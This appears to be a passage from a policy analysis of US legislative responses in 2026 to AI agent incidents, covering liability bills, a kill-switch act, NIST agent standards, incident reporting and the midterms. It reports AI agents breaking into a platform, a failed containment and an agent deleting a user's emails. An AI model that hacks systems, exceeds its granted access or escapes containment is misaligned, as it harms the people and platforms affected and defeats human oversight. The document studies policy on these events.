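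Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let victims sue developers. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would apply when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Nate Soares also compared an AI system's conduct to a person's when he spoke of "GPT's first felony". The draft would use this comparison to decide when the developer is liable, so nobody would have to prove that a model can commit a crime. A court might still have to decide what a person in the agent's position would have known.

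Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would allow lawsuits over hacking by agents. Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan would require developers to report serious incidents, including "loss of control over autonomous agents", so a term used mainly by safety researchers may become an official reporting category.

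Without waiting for a law, House Democratic committee leaders asked five leading companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Because the 48 hours start at detection, a company could take weeks to notice an incident and still meet the deadline.

The National Law Review expects the AI laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to remain the minimum that companies must meet, but Congress could still replace some of them. A House draft from June would have overridden some state laws, while Trahan's latest version would override only weaker ones.

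### Standards for assistants

The storyline of the assistant that makes a mess leads to the least dramatic policies. By March 2026 NIST had launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to plan how developers should build and secure agents. PYMNTS described the initiative's aims as partly competitive, because the centre in charge was meant to increase American influence over international standards.

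In November the Republican congressman Matt Van Epps proposed the AI INSIGHT Act for agents on civilian government networks. It would let agencies see which agents they have, switch them off, and give each one only the access its job requires. This last principle, called least privilege, would have saved Summer Yue's emails. Van Epps called every such agent "a new potential target for adversaries", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, so he was asking for protection against attackers. The same restrictions would also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes.

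### Incident or story?

Most legislators learn about an incident from a company's announcement and the news, so it is hard to separate the incident's effect on the policy debate from the effect of how it was told. The dates of the proposals help a little in telling the two apart.

| Measure | Storyline it fits best | First public step | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's standards initiative | Tricked or blundering assistant | By March | No binding rules for companies |
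| Executive order on advanced AI | Weapon | 2 June | Still voluntary |
| House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, then the FRONTIER Act | Badly secured product | 4 June | Trahan was rewriting it |
| AI AGENT Act | Tricked or blundering assistant | 29 June | Introduced, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rogue agent | 23 July | Introduced, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Rogue agent | 3 September | Introduced, not passed |
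| Stop Rogue AI Act | Rogue agent in name, assistant in content | 3 September | Introduced, not passed |
| White House accord | Badly secured product | 29 September | Signed, voluntary |

Half of these measures were public before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused them. The AI AGENT Act shows how an incident can become attached to an existing proposal. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June to "open up the marketplace for consumer AI agents" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). The bill would let verified agents use the large online platforms on their owners' behalf, with protections for privacy and security.

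Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that he cited the incident when he presented the bill. The bill would open more platforms to agents, which is an unusual response to an attack in which agents broke into a platform. The incident probably gave Warner an occasion to promote the bill rather than a reason to write it.

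The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it already had a legal text and sponsors from both parties. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists five advocacy groups that had given statements of support. The sponsors had probably been working on the bill before they knew what OpenAI's models had done. Latham was in a similar position in 1984, when a question from outside gave people already working on the subject a chance to act.

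The attack did contribute to the debate. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Containment had failed in July, so the facts of the incident would have suggested this even without dramatic headlines.

The best evidence that the way a story is told can affect policy separately from any security incident comes from a resignation. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, soon afterwards, unnamed people told Semafor his resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. The July attack had already been public for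 weeks, so a worried insider seems to have moved these senators more than the attack had. But WLRN calls the bill "revived", so Coxon may only have brought back an old proposal, and people involved in a negotiation have their own reasons for telling reporters what motivated it.

Heavy coverage also didn't lead to a federal law on agents before the elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September, after two months of stories about rogue agents, that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure by November, a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Speaker Mike Johnson had said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House was leaving until after the elections.

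After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the Australian prime minister announced a new regulator. The United States had similar break-ins and much the same headlines, but its government settled for a voluntary accord. The difference is one reason to think that a country's politics affect policy more than its news coverage does. However, this is only one comparison, and the Australian regulator may not be given the powers it needs.

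### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The poll asked about the two together, but the other evidence suggests that voters were mostly concerned about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. WilmerHale says candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which involves the security of AI agents.

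Congress showed the same priorities after the vote. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with how data centres affect household energy costs. Republicans and Democrats also tried to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress had to pass anyway. Their effort followed a spying scandal that involved no AI agent but gave Congress a familiar story.

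The new Democratic majorities will be able to investigate companies much more easily than they can regulate them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. Trump's executive orders also remain in force, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). Democrats disagree among themselves too, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

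Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. That would make a strict bill easier to write but harder to pass. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, because the public had become more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

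Two plans would give Congress better information about the next incident. One of them, the ROOT CAUSE Act, is among the Republican bills from November and would create a board to investigate major cyberattacks, including those linked to AI. The board's findings could not make anyone liable, which might encourage companies to cooperate. But the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no enforcement power.

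The other is the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress. Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, is one of its leaders. The caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, so in the first days after an incident it may get the same account from the company that the press gets.
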